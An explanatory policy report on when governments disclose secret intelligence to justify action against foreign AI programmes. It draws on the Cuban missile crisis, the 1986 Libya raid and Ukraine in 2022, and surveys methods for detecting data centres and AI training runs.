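# Publishing intelligence to justify action against AI development programmes

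## What is disclosed, to whom, and why AI is a hard case

Governments sometimes act to stop or slow another state's weapons programme, and the case for acting often rests on secret intelligence. Releasing some of that intelligence can persuade other governments and the public that the action is justified, but it can also destroy the source. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), because they restrict the sale of AI chips to rivals and, since 2026, have bombed data centres.

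The best-known release of this kind took place on 25 October 1962, when Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba (*UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, 1962). Three of the photographs showed the same area near San Cristóbal. In late August it was open countryside. One day in the week before the address it had a few tents and new spur roads, and 24 hours later it held a missile battalion with seven missile trailers and four launchers. Stevenson pointed out that the missiles were identical to ones the Soviet Union had paraded in Moscow. He admitted that no warheads were yet visible at a second type of site, and he challenged the Soviet Union to have a UN team let in.

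In the early hours of 6 April 2026, an airstrike hit the data centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which supported Iran's national AI platform. *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (The Boston Globe, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor Israel took credit, and cites no official reason for the choice of building. The closest thing to an official reason was Israel's general statement that it would attack alleged military infrastructure within Iran's academic institutions, reported in *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (The New Arab, 2026).

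Even in 1962, though, the Security Council saw the evidence only after the United States had decided to act. Stevenson displayed it three days after President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba.

### Intelligence, assessments and secrets

Intelligence is information about other states that a government collects and interprets, much of it in secret. An assessment is the judgement that analysts draw from it. In the Cuban case, the assessment came about a day after the photographs it was based on. A U-2 spy plane took 928 pictures in six minutes on 14 October, according to Sherman Kent's *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972), an article in the journal of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Interpreters began studying the film the next morning, and by late afternoon they were sure enough to report large surface-to-surface missiles.

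A confidence level describes how solid analysts think the basis for a judgement is. American agencies commonly use low, moderate and high. Confidence differs from probability: analysts may think an event likely but have low confidence because, for instance, the judgement rests entirely on one untested informant. Kent, one of the CIA officers whom Washington sent to brief allied leaders, told President de Gaulle of France which missile sites in Cuba were confirmed, probable or possible. According to his report of the trip, the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*, he also told de Gaulle that the Americans could not positively identify any warheads but thought it highly probable that they were there.

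Declassification is the formal decision that material no longer needs protection as a secret. Disclosure is broader and covers any release of intelligence, or of conclusions drawn from it, to people not cleared to see it. A government can disclose a document to a foreign leader while keeping it classified for everyone else. Under pressure, the distinction can become unclear. Kent wrote in 1972 that he had passed an "unclassified map" around the North Atlantic Council, the governing body of NATO. He had been more candid in his 1962 memorandum, where he wrote that he had cut the map out of his own copy of an intelligence report, trimmed off the code words and the classification marking, and never got it back.

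Governments usually withhold intelligence to protect sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques that produce it. A state that learns how it was observed can hide better next time. When a French journalist asked Kent how high the aircraft was when it took the pictures, Kent said that this was secret. Some of these secrets last a long time. The public version of Kent's article has nine lines deleted right after he says that photointerpreters could recognise the missile equipment, where one would expect him to explain how.

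### From export restriction to attack

The more severe an intervention is, the more damage it does if the accusation turns out to be false. At the mild end, a government forbids its own companies to export certain goods, such as advanced AI chips. A sanction goes further and penalises a named person, company or institution, for example by freezing its assets or banning business with it. The United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned Sharif University before the bombing, over accusations that it had cooperated with entities involved in Iran's military and nuclear activities. Sabotage damages a programme covertly, through software or by physical means. An attack uses open military force.

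The quarantine of 1962 falls between a sanction and an attack, since it used warships to stop deliveries but destroyed nothing. Stevenson argued that the American republics could have invaded, bombed the bases, blockaded all imports, including food and medicine, or done nothing, and he called the course they chose "perfectly graduated" to the threat.

Governments do not reliably present more evidence for more destructive actions, though it seems they should, since a ministry can take a company off a sanctions list when the evidence fails but nobody can reverse an airstrike. A sanction has to name its target, so it makes some accusation public. Sabotage works best when nobody claims it, and a state that does not admit to an action has no occasion to present evidence for it. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010, and neither the American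 nor the Israeli government, which most observers hold responsible, has formally acknowledged it.

### Four audiences

A government can disclose intelligence to the public, allies, the accused state or international inspectors. Each audience needs different information and can do different harm with it. In October 1962 American officials prepared several versions of the same material within four days, as Kent's two accounts and Stevenson's address show.

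| Audience | What American officials showed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| President de Gaulle, 22 October | Photographs, number of sites, state of readiness, estimated warhead yields | Private briefing in his office |
| North Atlantic Council, 22 October | A prepared text and one map of missile ranges | No photographs |
| British press, 23 October | Photographs, for print and television | No locations, no number of sites |
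| French press, 24 October | Four photographs to reproduce | The original plan let journalists look but not copy |
| Security Council, 25 October | Enlarged photographs with maps of the locations | "A portion of the evidence" |

The limits on what could be shown loosened within days. On 23 October Kent was cutting place names and orientation maps off the prints for the French press, and two days later Stevenson pointed to the same kind of detail in front of the Soviet ambassador. The rule against copying in Paris lasted less than a day, because the London papers had already printed the pictures. But Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* reports that the United States published only a handful of its low-altitude photographs of the missile sites in the fifty years after the crisis. The low-altitude photographs had shown that the missiles were not yet ready to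 fire, which gave Kennedy confidence that he had time to negotiate.

Allied leaders asked for very little evidence. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, spent a few seconds on the photographs and said that if Kennedy was convinced, that was good enough for him. De Gaulle told the American envoy, Dean Acheson, that he needed no evidence, since Kennedy would not have sent a man of such standing to misinform him. Kent concluded that these leaders were judging the word of Kennedy and his envoys.

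The public was harder to convince. Macmillan's private secretary worried about how a strong statement of support would be received without "incontrovertible proof", and the next morning's British papers were almost all sceptical. In Paris, André Fontaine of *Le Monde* wrote that American intelligence services sometimes make mistakes. Kent then briefed him, first warning that neither of them had the training to tell whether the terrain in the photographs was Cuban. Fontaine said he was prepared to believe it anyway, because Fidel Castro had just complained in a speech about American aircraft over Cuba. That complaint had unintentionally confirmed that the photographs could be real. Kent, a CIA officer writing about one of the agency's successes, thought most people accepted the story, but he conceded that nobody could know how many readers felt deceived.

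Telling the accused state first gives it a chance to explain or back down, but also to hide the evidence or finish the work. Macmillan wondered aloud whether Kennedy should have confronted the Soviet leader privately and given him an ultimatum. When the Soviet foreign minister told Kennedy in person that there were no such missiles in Cuba, Kennedy didn't mention the photographs. Stevenson later explained that the government was still "assembling the evidence". Stevenson also argued that delay would have let the Soviet Union complete the sites while the Security Council debated.

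Inspectors are the only audience that can check a claim on site. Stevenson offered to direct a UN team to the sites "very quickly", but Cuba never admitted one. According to Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, national agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international bodies have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove the allegation. Agencies therefore have to share leads with inspectors, as they have with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over Iran, though Acton notes that this is controversial and risky for both sides. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that such bodies are valuable partly because they can keep secrets. States often want to expose a violation but fear revealing their sources and methods, and a properly equipped organisation can analyse the intelligence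 and act on it without publishing it.

Governments may stay silent about violations to protect the rules as well as their sources. In a companion study, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken the rules it is supposed to defend, because it shows other states how common cheating is and makes it look more threatening to them. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. If Carnegie and Carson are right, the public record of known violations is incomplete for reasons unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

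### Why a server hall is harder to read than a missile site

AI work is weapons-relevant if it develops or runs systems that would contribute materially to weapons, military operations or large cyberattacks. "Materially" excludes trivial connections, such as an army running its payroll on a rented server. AI is a hard case because most AI chips, data centres and models are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes, often at the same time.

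According to Kent, even the best photographs of the missile sites "conveyed next to nothing in themselves" to an untrained eye. People who had seen Soviet bases before could recognise an anti-aircraft site by its layout, a six-pointed star. For the long-range missiles, they had to trust the interpreters, who knew, for example, that an object like a large tent was the air-conditioned shelter for checking the missiles before launch. But the missile had a known shape that the interpreters could recognise, and a rival team with the same training could have checked their reading. Once everyone agreed on what the object was, nobody could claim that it was for civilian use.

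None of this applies to a server hall. An analyst can estimate its size and perhaps its power supply from above, but what the chips are computing depends on software and data, so an operator can switch them from a civilian task to a military one without altering the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how one state might check another's AI work when the other is determined to conceal it. They warn that covert data centres may be hard to detect and that it is likely to be difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside signs such as power consumption. Developers may also be able to spread the training of one model over many smaller sites, so that no single building stands out.

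The reports on Sharif University show how hard it is to settle a dispute over military use. Its president said that staff at the AI centre had spent two years training models in Persian. In *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026), a student who worked there said the centre had no military connection. A student newsletter from another Tehran university said that parts of the campus that came under attack did drone research. Both accounts could be true, and a picture of the building would not settle the question. Amir Rashidi, an Iranian cybersecurity specialist quoted in a New York Times article that The Boston Globe reprinted, thought the university probably had a dual-use role but questioned what that proved: "In a country like Iran, everything has a dual-use function."

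The "dual-use" label is no easier to limit elsewhere. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that commercial data centres in the Gulf states became dual-use once they served the American military. The label therefore conveys rather little about a data centre. To justify an intervention, a government has to show what the military use was and how much it mattered, and that evidence is more likely to come from documents, intercepted messages or people inside the programme than from overhead imagery. Exposing those sources would also do the government the most harm.

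### Norms, law and the missing inspectors

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about what a government should show when it accuses another state or acts against it. A legal duty, by contrast, binds the state whether or not anyone expects compliance, and other states can demand redress for a breach. The UN Charter obliges a state that uses force in self-defence to report this to the Security Council immediately, but it sets no standard for the evidence in the report. The Charter did not require Stevenson to bring photographs. He brought them to what he called "the court of world opinion" because the Soviet ambassador had said the United States could not prove its case. A government that ignores a disclosure norm does not break the law by doing so, but it may lose credibility and find allies slower to help.

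For AI the fourth audience is missing, because no international body has a mandate to inspect AI programmes. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart examined methods for verifying agreements that did not yet exist, and judged that the vast majority needed years of research before anyone could use them. They thought physical inspections to count chips could begin at once, given access. There is currently no inspectorate that could receive a government's evidence on a foreign AI programme in confidence, or that an accused government could invite in to help clear its name.

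No AI dispute has run its full course, so the closest substitutes are disputes over nuclear and chemical weapons. In some of these, a government made an accusation and released part of its evidence, inspectors went in, and later findings showed who had been right. The comparison is weakest on physical evidence, because nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can sample, while an operator can copy a model to another country or delete it. It is also weak on rules, because the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties define what their members may not do, but no comparable treaty limits which AI models a state may train. An accuser therefore has to argue both that the work exists and that it is dangerous. Private companies with civilian customers and commercial secrets also do much of the work in AI, which makes them a party to these disputes in a way that no company was in the Cuban missile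 crisis.

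## What evidence of weapons-relevant AI work can show

An accusation about a foreign AI programme usually combines four claims: that the programme exists, that it is large enough to matter, that it can do something dangerous, and that its purpose is military. A government may have excellent evidence for one claim and almost none for another. Much of the public research on such evidence comes from people studying how states could verify future AI agreements, and it covers existence and scale far more than purpose.

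| Evidence | Existence | Scale | Capability | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use | Good for large sites | Good, within a margin | Weak | Very weak |
| Chip purchases and shipments | Good | Sets an upper limit | Weak | Very weak |
| Hiring and finance | Suggestive | Rough | Suggestive | Some |
| Intercepted communications | Good | Varies | Varies | Strong, if complete |
| Insiders | Good | Good | Good | Strong, if honest |
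| Published research | Open work only | Sometimes | Good | Weak |
| Captured documents | Good | Good | Claims only | Strong, if genuine |
| Captured models | Good | Rough | Strong | Weak |

### Satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because it has to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group, which keeps a public database of AI data centres, tells them apart from warehouses and factories. Its analysts look for cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate how much electricity the computers draw. They estimate the number of chips from that figure and from what they know about which chips the owner was buying at the time.

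The results are good for an outsider's estimate. For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied about 210 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

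Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the same site, estimated in September 2026 that it held computing power equal to 199,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a common unit. The entry lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Outside analysts could estimate the site's computing power but had to guess who was using it, even though this was an American company's data centre with public permits and no attempt at secrecy.

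A series of images can show whether a site is active and can contradict its owner's claims. In Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, analysts concluded from coloured blur on the cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances that two buildings were running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground. Later images suggest that the frame was only nearing completion in August, though the builder may have meant something else by "steel structures". Such images cannot reveal the chips in a building or what they are doing, according to the same report.

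Small sites escape this kind of search. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the detection limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. The limit rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that operators aren't hiding their sites. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

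Satellite images are the easiest evidence to publish. A newspaper or a university can buy a recent high-resolution image for hundreds or a few thousand dollars and check the government's interpretation of it. A government that does not want to reveal how sharp its own satellite images are can release a commercial image of the same building instead.

### Electricity

Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, so utility records can help reveal them. But factories that run continuously show the same pattern, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137 in the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on how to enforce it, suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none hides a data centre. The draft also notes that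 states can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. Outsiders can check the data only if the utility releases its records.

Measurements taken closer to the chips give more information about the work. Developers first train a model, adjusting it against large amounts of data, and then run it for users, which is called inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the incoming supply could detect this rhythm. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise tested defeated most five-minute checks,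 but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training with the disguise needed roughly two to nearly four times as much computing to reach the same result.

None of those readings came from a real data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured real hardware, but only one chip. They clamped a current probe around its power cables and recorded five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, though a violator would presumably look for others. An improved detector caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the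 time after they added a rule aimed at that disguise.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a method in which an inspector records the power pattern of the operator's declared work and then flags whatever doesn't match, so the inspector doesn't need to know in advance what cheating looks like. The method requires temporary access to the operator's machines.

Even if these methods work well, they can show only whether a site is training a model, not what the training is for. Training a model to tutor schoolchildren can produce the same rhythm as training one to select targets. Kimpson and his co-authors caution that their meter detects "a periodic schedule, not training itself", and other machinery with a similar cycle would set it off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider this kind of classification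 too coarse to enforce a ban on particular types of AI development. It also requires a meter at the site. A state might accept one under an agreement, but a government acting against a rival without an agreement would have to plant one, and publishing the readings would prompt the rival to look for it.

### Chips, money and staff

TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the world's most advanced chips, and three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. According to the notes to the draft treaty, even a classified state programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some stage.

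Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of the rest could also be traced, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for and limit the size of any hidden cluster. That limit is high, since a million chips would fill several of the biggest data centres in the world. And although sales records show who owns the chips, the owner may have moved them, rented them out or used them for something the seller never heard about.

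Manufacturers and distributors can check a published claim against their own records, but the public mostly has to trust what they report. Publishing those records would expose customers' business secrets and could show a smuggling network which of its middlemen the government is watching.

Hiring and spending are slightly better evidence of purpose. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that agencies use financial intelligence to spot chip rentals and recruitment by covert projects. He estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the most capable models, so a group of them joining an unknown employer should attract attention. If that employer is also recruiting missile engineers, a military purpose becomes more likely. Baker and colleagues propose comparing what an organisation says with what it would plausibly want.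 For instance, a large AI company's claim to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations would warrant further scrutiny.

These proposals are brief, and neither paper tests them on a real case. They also miss small teams. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop, an amount of hardware he calls effectively undetectable. As AI systems take over more of the research, developers will hire fewer people and so leave less of a trail. Reporters can check job advertisements and company registers but not bank records, and a government that publishes bank records reveals which banks it can access.

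### Intercepts and insiders

An intercepted order to adapt a model for a targeting system would reveal more about the model's purpose than even many photographs of the building. Agencies can collect such messages without the other state's cooperation, which Baker and colleagues count as an advantage of national intelligence over most other methods.

Intercepted conversations are hard for third parties to verify. Readers of a published transcript have to trust the government about who was speaking, whether the translation is right and what was said before and after. Probably only another agency with its own intercepts could confirm the quotation. Even an accurate transcript can mislead, because officials boast to their superiors about projects that barely work. Publishing the quotation would also reveal to the speakers which line was being monitored, and they would stop using it.

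An engineer inside the programme can explain what a model is for, who asked for it and how it performed. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start sooner than most technical methods, because they need no new equipment. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. It would be hard to keep that many people quiet, but a government that expects leaks would use a smaller, vetted group.

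Scher would encourage informants with money and asylum for their families. He points to the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over two billion dollars since 2010. Rewards that large also give people a reason to exaggerate, and there is no dependable test for lying. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. A second informant who has never met the first is therefore more useful than further detail from the first. Journalists can interview a defector who is safe abroad but not an informant who still works in the programme, and in a small team the published details may identify the source.

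### Papers, documents and models

Anyone competent can check published research, and the government can cite it without revealing secrets. It is good evidence of what a group knows how to do. The IAEA already collects scientific literature as part of its nuclear inspections, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. However, it works only on groups that aren't hiding their research. A paper on steering groups of drones also doesn't show what the work is for, even if it comes from a military university, because the same methods help with crop surveys and rescue work.

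Documents that were never meant for publication can close that gap. Research is difficult and researchers write things down, so, as Scher observes, a search often turns up a paper trail. A contract with a defence ministry or a report of a weapons test can tie a model to a military use. Such documents can also mislead, because files also contain many unfunded proposals and cancelled plans. Outside experts can check a document's names, dates and layout if they see all of it, but a government that blacks out parts to protect its source may remove the details they need.

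A captured model is the most direct evidence of capability, since experts can run and test it, but they would first have to show whose model it is. Scher and Thiergart list confirming that evaluators have the right model among the main difficulties of testing a rival's AI, even when the rival cooperates. A rival that doesn't cooperate can say that the file isn't its own or that the accuser altered it. Tests of AI capabilities are also immature. Even a dangerous capability doesn't prove that the developer wanted a weapon, since a company trying to build a programming assistant may produce a general-purpose model that can plan a cyberattack.

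### From scale to purpose, in odds

Invented numbers can help illustrate the difference between showing scale and showing purpose. An analyst suspects that a computing cluster serves a prohibited weapons project. Before considering its size or its guards, she puts the probability at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

She then learns that the cluster is very large and that soldiers guard it. She judges that this would be four times as likely if the cluster served a weapons project as if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 out of 23, or about 17%. Later she obtains an internal document that describes the weapons work. Its likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds become 40 to 19, a probability of about 68%.

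| | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Size and military guards | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Internal document | 10 | 40 to 19 | 68% |

If the government publishes the satellite images but keeps the document secret, a reader who shares the analyst's starting point gets to 17% and has good reason to doubt the accusation. If officials say that a document exists but don't show it, he might give their word a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises his estimate to about 30%. He and the analyst disagree because they have seen different evidence, and both may be reasoning correctly.

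More pictures would hardly help him. The ratio for size and guards is low because innocent sites are often large and guarded too, and a sharper image of the same building doesn't change that. Even the analyst, at 68%, would need another piece of evidence almost as strong as the document to reach 95%.

It would also have to be independent of the evidence she already has. She can multiply the ratios only if the document and the guards are separate signs of the truth. If the document is a request for more guards, she has already counted part of it. If a document like this has a 5% chance of turning up when the cluster is innocent, because someone forged it or misread a proposal, its ratio cannot exceed 20, however explicit the text.

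Governments can easily publish evidence of a facility's scale, using commercial images, permits and electricity data. A public case can therefore contain many pages of accurate material about a building without making the accusation much more probable.

### When the proof contains the method

Nobody could have built a missile from the photographs that Stevenson showed the Security Council, but proof that an AI model has a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. To convince experts, a government might have to describe how the developers trained the model or which instructions make it produce the dangerous result.

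Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine this risk for joint research between rival states. They warn that shared technical work can advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, or expose secrets from other fields. For example, tests of whether a model could assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons draw on sensitive knowledge. The paper is about cooperation, but a public accusation would release the same kinds of information to a much larger audience.

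Nuclear and chemical secrets carry some of this risk too, but someone who reads a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, while using a training technique takes chips that the reader may already own. If half of the recent techniques took fewer than eight H100s to develop, a university group could probably try out a published one. Scher adds, however, that several of the most important techniques bring their full benefit only in very large training runs. The readers who gained most would then be the states and companies that already have large clusters, including the accuser's other rivals. Anyone who obtains the file of a captured model has the capability itself and does not need to reproduce anything.

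Baker and colleagues point out that explaining how violators are caught lets outsiders test and trust the detection methods, but also helps violators get around them. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. That can work when the published details don't reveal the confidential ones. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. They also consider research on verifying AI agreements one of the safer things for rivals to share.

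Evidence of what a model can do is harder to split into a part to publish and a part to keep secret. A government can announce that a foreign model passed a test of dangerous capabilities and withhold the test, but then nobody outside the government can repeat it. To have the result checked, the government would have to let a few trusted experts run the model in private, and everyone else would have to rely on their word.

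## How governments decide what to release

The officials who want to publish intelligence are seldom the ones who collected it. A foreign ministry or a president's staff needs support for a policy and asks what it can show the public. The agency that owns the source then explains what it would lose if the intelligence were published. What the public sees depends a good deal on how the two sides settle this.

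### From request to release

Some governments are more willing than others to ask for intelligence to be released. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Reagan White House used intelligence to advance its foreign policy "regardless of security implications". In 1983 it played the intercepted cockpit conversations of a Soviet pilot as he shot down a South Korean airliner. In 1988 a decrypted Iraqi military message about the use of poison gas against Kurds became public. Johnson attributes this to an atmosphere in which a foreign policy gain mattered more than the loss of a source.

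The next step is a review by the agency that owns the source. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, presumes that sensitive material stays secret, but lets a senior agency official declassify it in exceptional cases if the public interest outweighs the expected damage. Under pressure, officials sometimes skip the review. In November 1985 the Washington Post reported that Poland had supplied Nicaragua with at least two helicopters, citing "government officials with access to the latest intelligence reports". The Intercept's *Reagan Administration “Cavalierly” Leaked NSA Signals Intelligence* (2016) recounts the episode from the perspective of the NSA analyst who wrote the intelligence report, which the administration had apparently leaked without telling the agency.

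Intelligence agencies can protect themselves by telling politicians less, because politicians can't release what they don't know. Carnegie suggests in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* that fear of exposure may explain why intelligence officials withheld details even from President Trump, who had a history of inadvertent disclosures.

If the agency agrees, it removes or blurs whatever points to the source. In 1962, Sherman Kent cut out such details with scissors. American agencies now often write a "tearline" version of a report in advance, which gives the substance without revealing how they learned it. Blurring makes a release safer but harder for outsiders to check.

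Officials then decide how certain to sound. If analysts wrote "probably", a speechwriter will be tempted to leave it out. Sounding certain can also reveal the source. An official who says he is sure that a foreign leader gave a particular order has more or less admitted that someone overheard or read it.

Governments can reduce the risk by choosing who receives the intelligence. Before relying on intercepted Libyan messages in 1986, Reagan sent emissaries who described the intelligence orally to European heads of government. Timing also matters, because an early release gives the accused state more time to hide the evidence, while a late one looks like an excuse for a decision already made.

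The last step is to prepare for rebuttal, which governments sometimes do badly. On 3 February 2022 the US State Department's spokesman announced that Russia planned to film a fake attack, with corpses and actors, as a pretext for invading Ukraine. When a reporter asked for the evidence, the spokesman replied that he had just delivered it, meaning his own statement. The accusation may have been right, but he had nothing else to offer anyone who doubted it.

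### A rule for releasing

All this bargaining comes down to comparing gains and losses. As a simple rule, a government should release an item when p × V is greater than q × C. p is how much the item adds to the chance of winning the support the government needs, and V is what that support is worth. q is the chance of losing the source, and C is what the source would have been worth in future.

Suppose a government wants support for action against a foreign AI laboratory and values that support at 100, an invented figure. It holds a satellite photograph and an intercepted message from inside the laboratory.

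| Item | p | Gain (p × V) | q | C | Cost (q × C) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, published | 10% | 10 | 5% | 20 | 1 | +9 |
| Intercept, published | 30% | 30 | 70% | 80 | 56 | −26 |
| Intercept, inspectors only | 20% | 20 | 10% | 80 | 8 | +12 |

Governments will often withhold their most persuasive evidence, because the qualities that make it persuasive also make it dangerous to publish. An intercepted message convinces readers if only a few people could have written or seen it, and for the same reason the laboratory can quickly work out where it leaked. A source like that is also hard to replace. A satellite photograph is less persuasive but safer to release, since one more image of a building reveals little about American satellites.

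In this example, the government does better to show the intercepted message to inspectors than to the public. The inspectors' support is less valuable, but they can keep the message secret. There are no inspectors for AI yet, so the government could instead show the message to a few allies and release the photograph to the public.

Small changes can reverse the result. The government should publish the intercept if the support is worth more than about 187, or if careful editing brings the chance of losing the source below 37.5%. It should also publish if the source is about to become worthless, for example because the laboratory is moving. Governments should therefore be most willing to publish their best evidence shortly before a war, when support matters most and some sources are about to lose their value.

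The rule doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Presidents and ministers get most of V, while the agency bears most of C, so they will tend to underrate C and the agency will tend to underrate V. The rule also doesn't account for whether an item is true. Because p measures only whether the item persuades people, a forged document that everyone believes would easily pass.

When a government publishes only photographs, the public can't tell whether the government is protecting a well-placed informant or has no other evidence, because it will say the same thing in both cases.

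### Libya, 1986

In 1986 the NSA intercepted three messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. On 25 March Tripoli ordered the embassy to attack Americans. On 4 April the embassy told Tripoli to expect results the next morning. Hours later a bomb went off in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, and killed or injured more than 230 people. In the third message the embassy reported success and boasted that nobody could trace the bombing to Libya.

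American aircraft bombed Libya on 14 April. That night Reagan described the intercepted Libyan messages on television, one by one, with their dates, and called the evidence "direct", "precise" and "irrefutable". Allied commanders in the Second World War had usually arranged another plausible explanation for what they knew from intercepts. Reagan offered none, so any listener could work out that the United States was reading Libya's coded traffic. A news magazine had hinted at this a week earlier. On 18 April Libya ordered its posts abroad to stop sending messages in cipher.

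In terms of the rule, q turned out to be close to 1. The losses also went beyond the Libyan messages, because the release made it harder for a time for the American government to use its own intelligence. The NSA held back further reports on terrorism until it had a new security system that delivered them only on paper and to named readers. The State Department and the White House's security staff complained that this was too slow, and the agency had to relax the restrictions.

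Der Spiegel (1996) reported that German and American services were suspected of rigging the cipher machines of Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose customers included Libya, Iran, Iraq and the Vatican. The suspicion rested partly on Reagan's claim to have irrefutable proof. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company. If Libya's machines were the source, Reagan was risking access to the messages of dozens of governments to expose Libya. An agency will set C much too low if it counts only the loss of the channel it is about to reveal.

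The gains are harder to find. Britain had agreed to let the bombers use its bases before the speech. France and Spain refused to let them cross their territory, and the UN General Assembly condemned the raid that November. Most Americans approved of the raid, but many of them would probably have taken the president's word. Reagan could have said that he had convincing evidence of Libyan orders without describing the messages, and he probably would not have lost any government's support. The accusation has held up well. East German secret police files, which reached the Americans after the Cold War, indicated that the East Germans had known of the Berlin bombing and condoned it.

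### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

The American and British releases before Russia's invasion of Ukraine seem to have been more worthwhile. In December 2021 American officials gave reporters satellite images and an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 22 January 2022 the British Foreign Office said that Moscow wanted to install a friendly leader in Kyiv and named a possible candidate, who denied the claim. The invasion began on 24 February.

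Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote that the American government had never revealed so much about an adversary "in such detail, so fast, and so relentlessly". But Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, place the releases in a campaign that started in January 2017, when American agencies publicly blamed Russia for interfering in the 2016 presidential election. Since then, the American and British governments had used intelligence more readily to expose covert action by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

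*Public intelligence as a strategic tool*, a journal article on the war, describes three uses of these disclosures: to deter, to counter the other side's story and to apply diplomatic pressure. They failed to deter Russia, which invaded anyway. They probably worked better against Russian propaganda, because anyone who had heard in early February that Moscow might stage an atrocity had reason to doubt the next one it reported. The diplomatic gain is the hardest to measure. The warnings gave Western governments time to prepare heavy sanctions, which they agreed on within days of the invasion, but the invasion itself would have persuaded most of them without the disclosures.

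No loss comparable to Tripoli's order of 18 April 1986 is publicly known, though neither government would want to publicise one. The method was safer than Reagan's because officials mostly published conclusions and kept the underlying messages and documents secret. Readers could check at least the claims about troops against commercial satellite photographs. The most valuable secret, the plan to invade, would no longer be secret once Russia carried it out.

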